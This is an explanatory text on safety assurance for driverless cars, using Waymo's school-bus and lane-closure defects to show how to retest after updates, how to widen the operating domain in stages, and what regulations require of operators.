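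Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised such summaries for playing down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers current data collection too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously. The finding that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets is not refuted by either objection. But both objections count against using it to answer concerns about a specific defect, such as a car that drives into a closed lane.

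### How much an update invalidates

After an update, the developer has to decide which evidence still applies. The developer can do this more easily by following the assurance argument's links from the changed part to the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that usually remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| A road removed from the map | The model's test results | Proof that every car receives the restriction and obeys it |
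| A new confidence cut-off | Checks of the data and labels | Misses and false alarms at the new cut-off, and the coverage of later checks |
| A retrained detector | Safety requirements, hardware tests | Error rates for every group, the coverage of each check, and the behaviour of all functions that use the output |
| A new set of sensors | The acceptance criterion | Nearly all results for perception, including the argument that old training images represent the new ones |
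| A new city | Hardware tests | How often each condition occurs, plus tests of local signs, vehicles and weather |

The school-bus defect appeared in an existing feature after Waymo's engineers changed the predictions. A test of prediction accuracy could have shown an improvement while the car's behaviour near school buses got worse. The developer therefore has to test every function that uses the changed output, and compare the car's behaviour as well as the model's predictions before and after the change.

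Running both versions on recorded encounters, as in the earlier search for new kinds of error, can also reduce the retesting. The new version can fail only in encounters where the old one also failed or where the two behave differently. This gives an upper limit:

λ_new ≤ λ_old + d × q

Here, λ_old and λ_new are the failure rates of the old and new versions, d is the share of encounters in which they behave differently in a way that could affect safety, and q is the share of those encounters in which the new version fails.

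Suppose the limit is five failures in a million encounters and the developer has shown that the old version stays below three. The update may then add at most two. If the versions differ in 1,000 of every million encounters, the new version may fail in at most 0.2 percent of those. To show this by the rule of three, the developer needs 1,500 such encounters without a failure. A computer has to replay about 1.5 million recordings to find them, and people then need to judge only those 1,500.

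A replay is most reliable for testing perception, because the recorded images stay the same regardless of the new software's output. If the new version would brake or turn differently, the recording no longer shows how other road users would react, so the developer needs a simulator or a test track. The recordings have to come from the conditions in which the new version will operate.

### Widening the ODD in stages

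A developer can collect evidence by starting with a small operational design domain and widening it. Developers usually start with simulation, then run test drives with a specialist at the wheel, then deploy a few driverless cars in a small area, and then add more cars, roads and hours. Waymo opened California freeways to its driverless service in November 2025 and added a much larger area in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After the ban, it planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

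Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first limits the harm from an unknown defect but also makes the defect harder to notice. The school-bus software led to 12 known citations in about seven weeks. If Waymo had installed it on only 5 percent of the fleet for the same period, the expected number of citations would have been 0.6, with a 55 percent chance of none. For a 95 percent chance of at least one, Waymo would have needed to install it on a quarter of the fleet. A pilot without incidents is therefore weak evidence that an update has no rare defects, and the developer should add targeted tests of the situations that the update could affect.

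The developer also has to choose the right unit of exposure. Suppose cars drive a million freeway miles in a pilot and meet 50 construction closures without entering any of them. The relevant sample is 50 closures, not a million miles, so the pilot only supports a failure rate below 6 percent per closure. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the cars would have to meet 3,000 independent closures, and the developer would have to stage or simulate most of them.

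For each stage, the developer should decide in advance how many of each type of dangerous encounter the vehicles must complete and which events will stop the expansion. The August expansion came less than two months after freeway driving had resumed, and the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. In hindsight, Waymo needed stronger evidence that its cars could handle closures before it expanded to more freeways. It is not publicly known whether Waymo had set such a threshold.

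### What the rules require

The US federal government does not approve automated vehicles before they go on the road. NHTSA intervenes through investigations and recalls, while states such as California issue permits, which they can restrict. A federal order requires operators to report crashes. Infobae reports that the order counts any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object as a crash, and that Waymo's cars were involved in 797 such crashes in six months.

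Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, monitor vehicles in use for safety-relevant incidents, fix any safety gaps it finds and report critical incidents to the approval authority. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring and reporting in service.

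ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It also covers the safety case and the period after release. It has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

A duty to monitor is more useful if it also covers dangerous events that do not involve a collision. The American order requires reports only of crashes, so it does not cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Much of the early public evidence about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses therefore came from school districts that counted the violations themselves.
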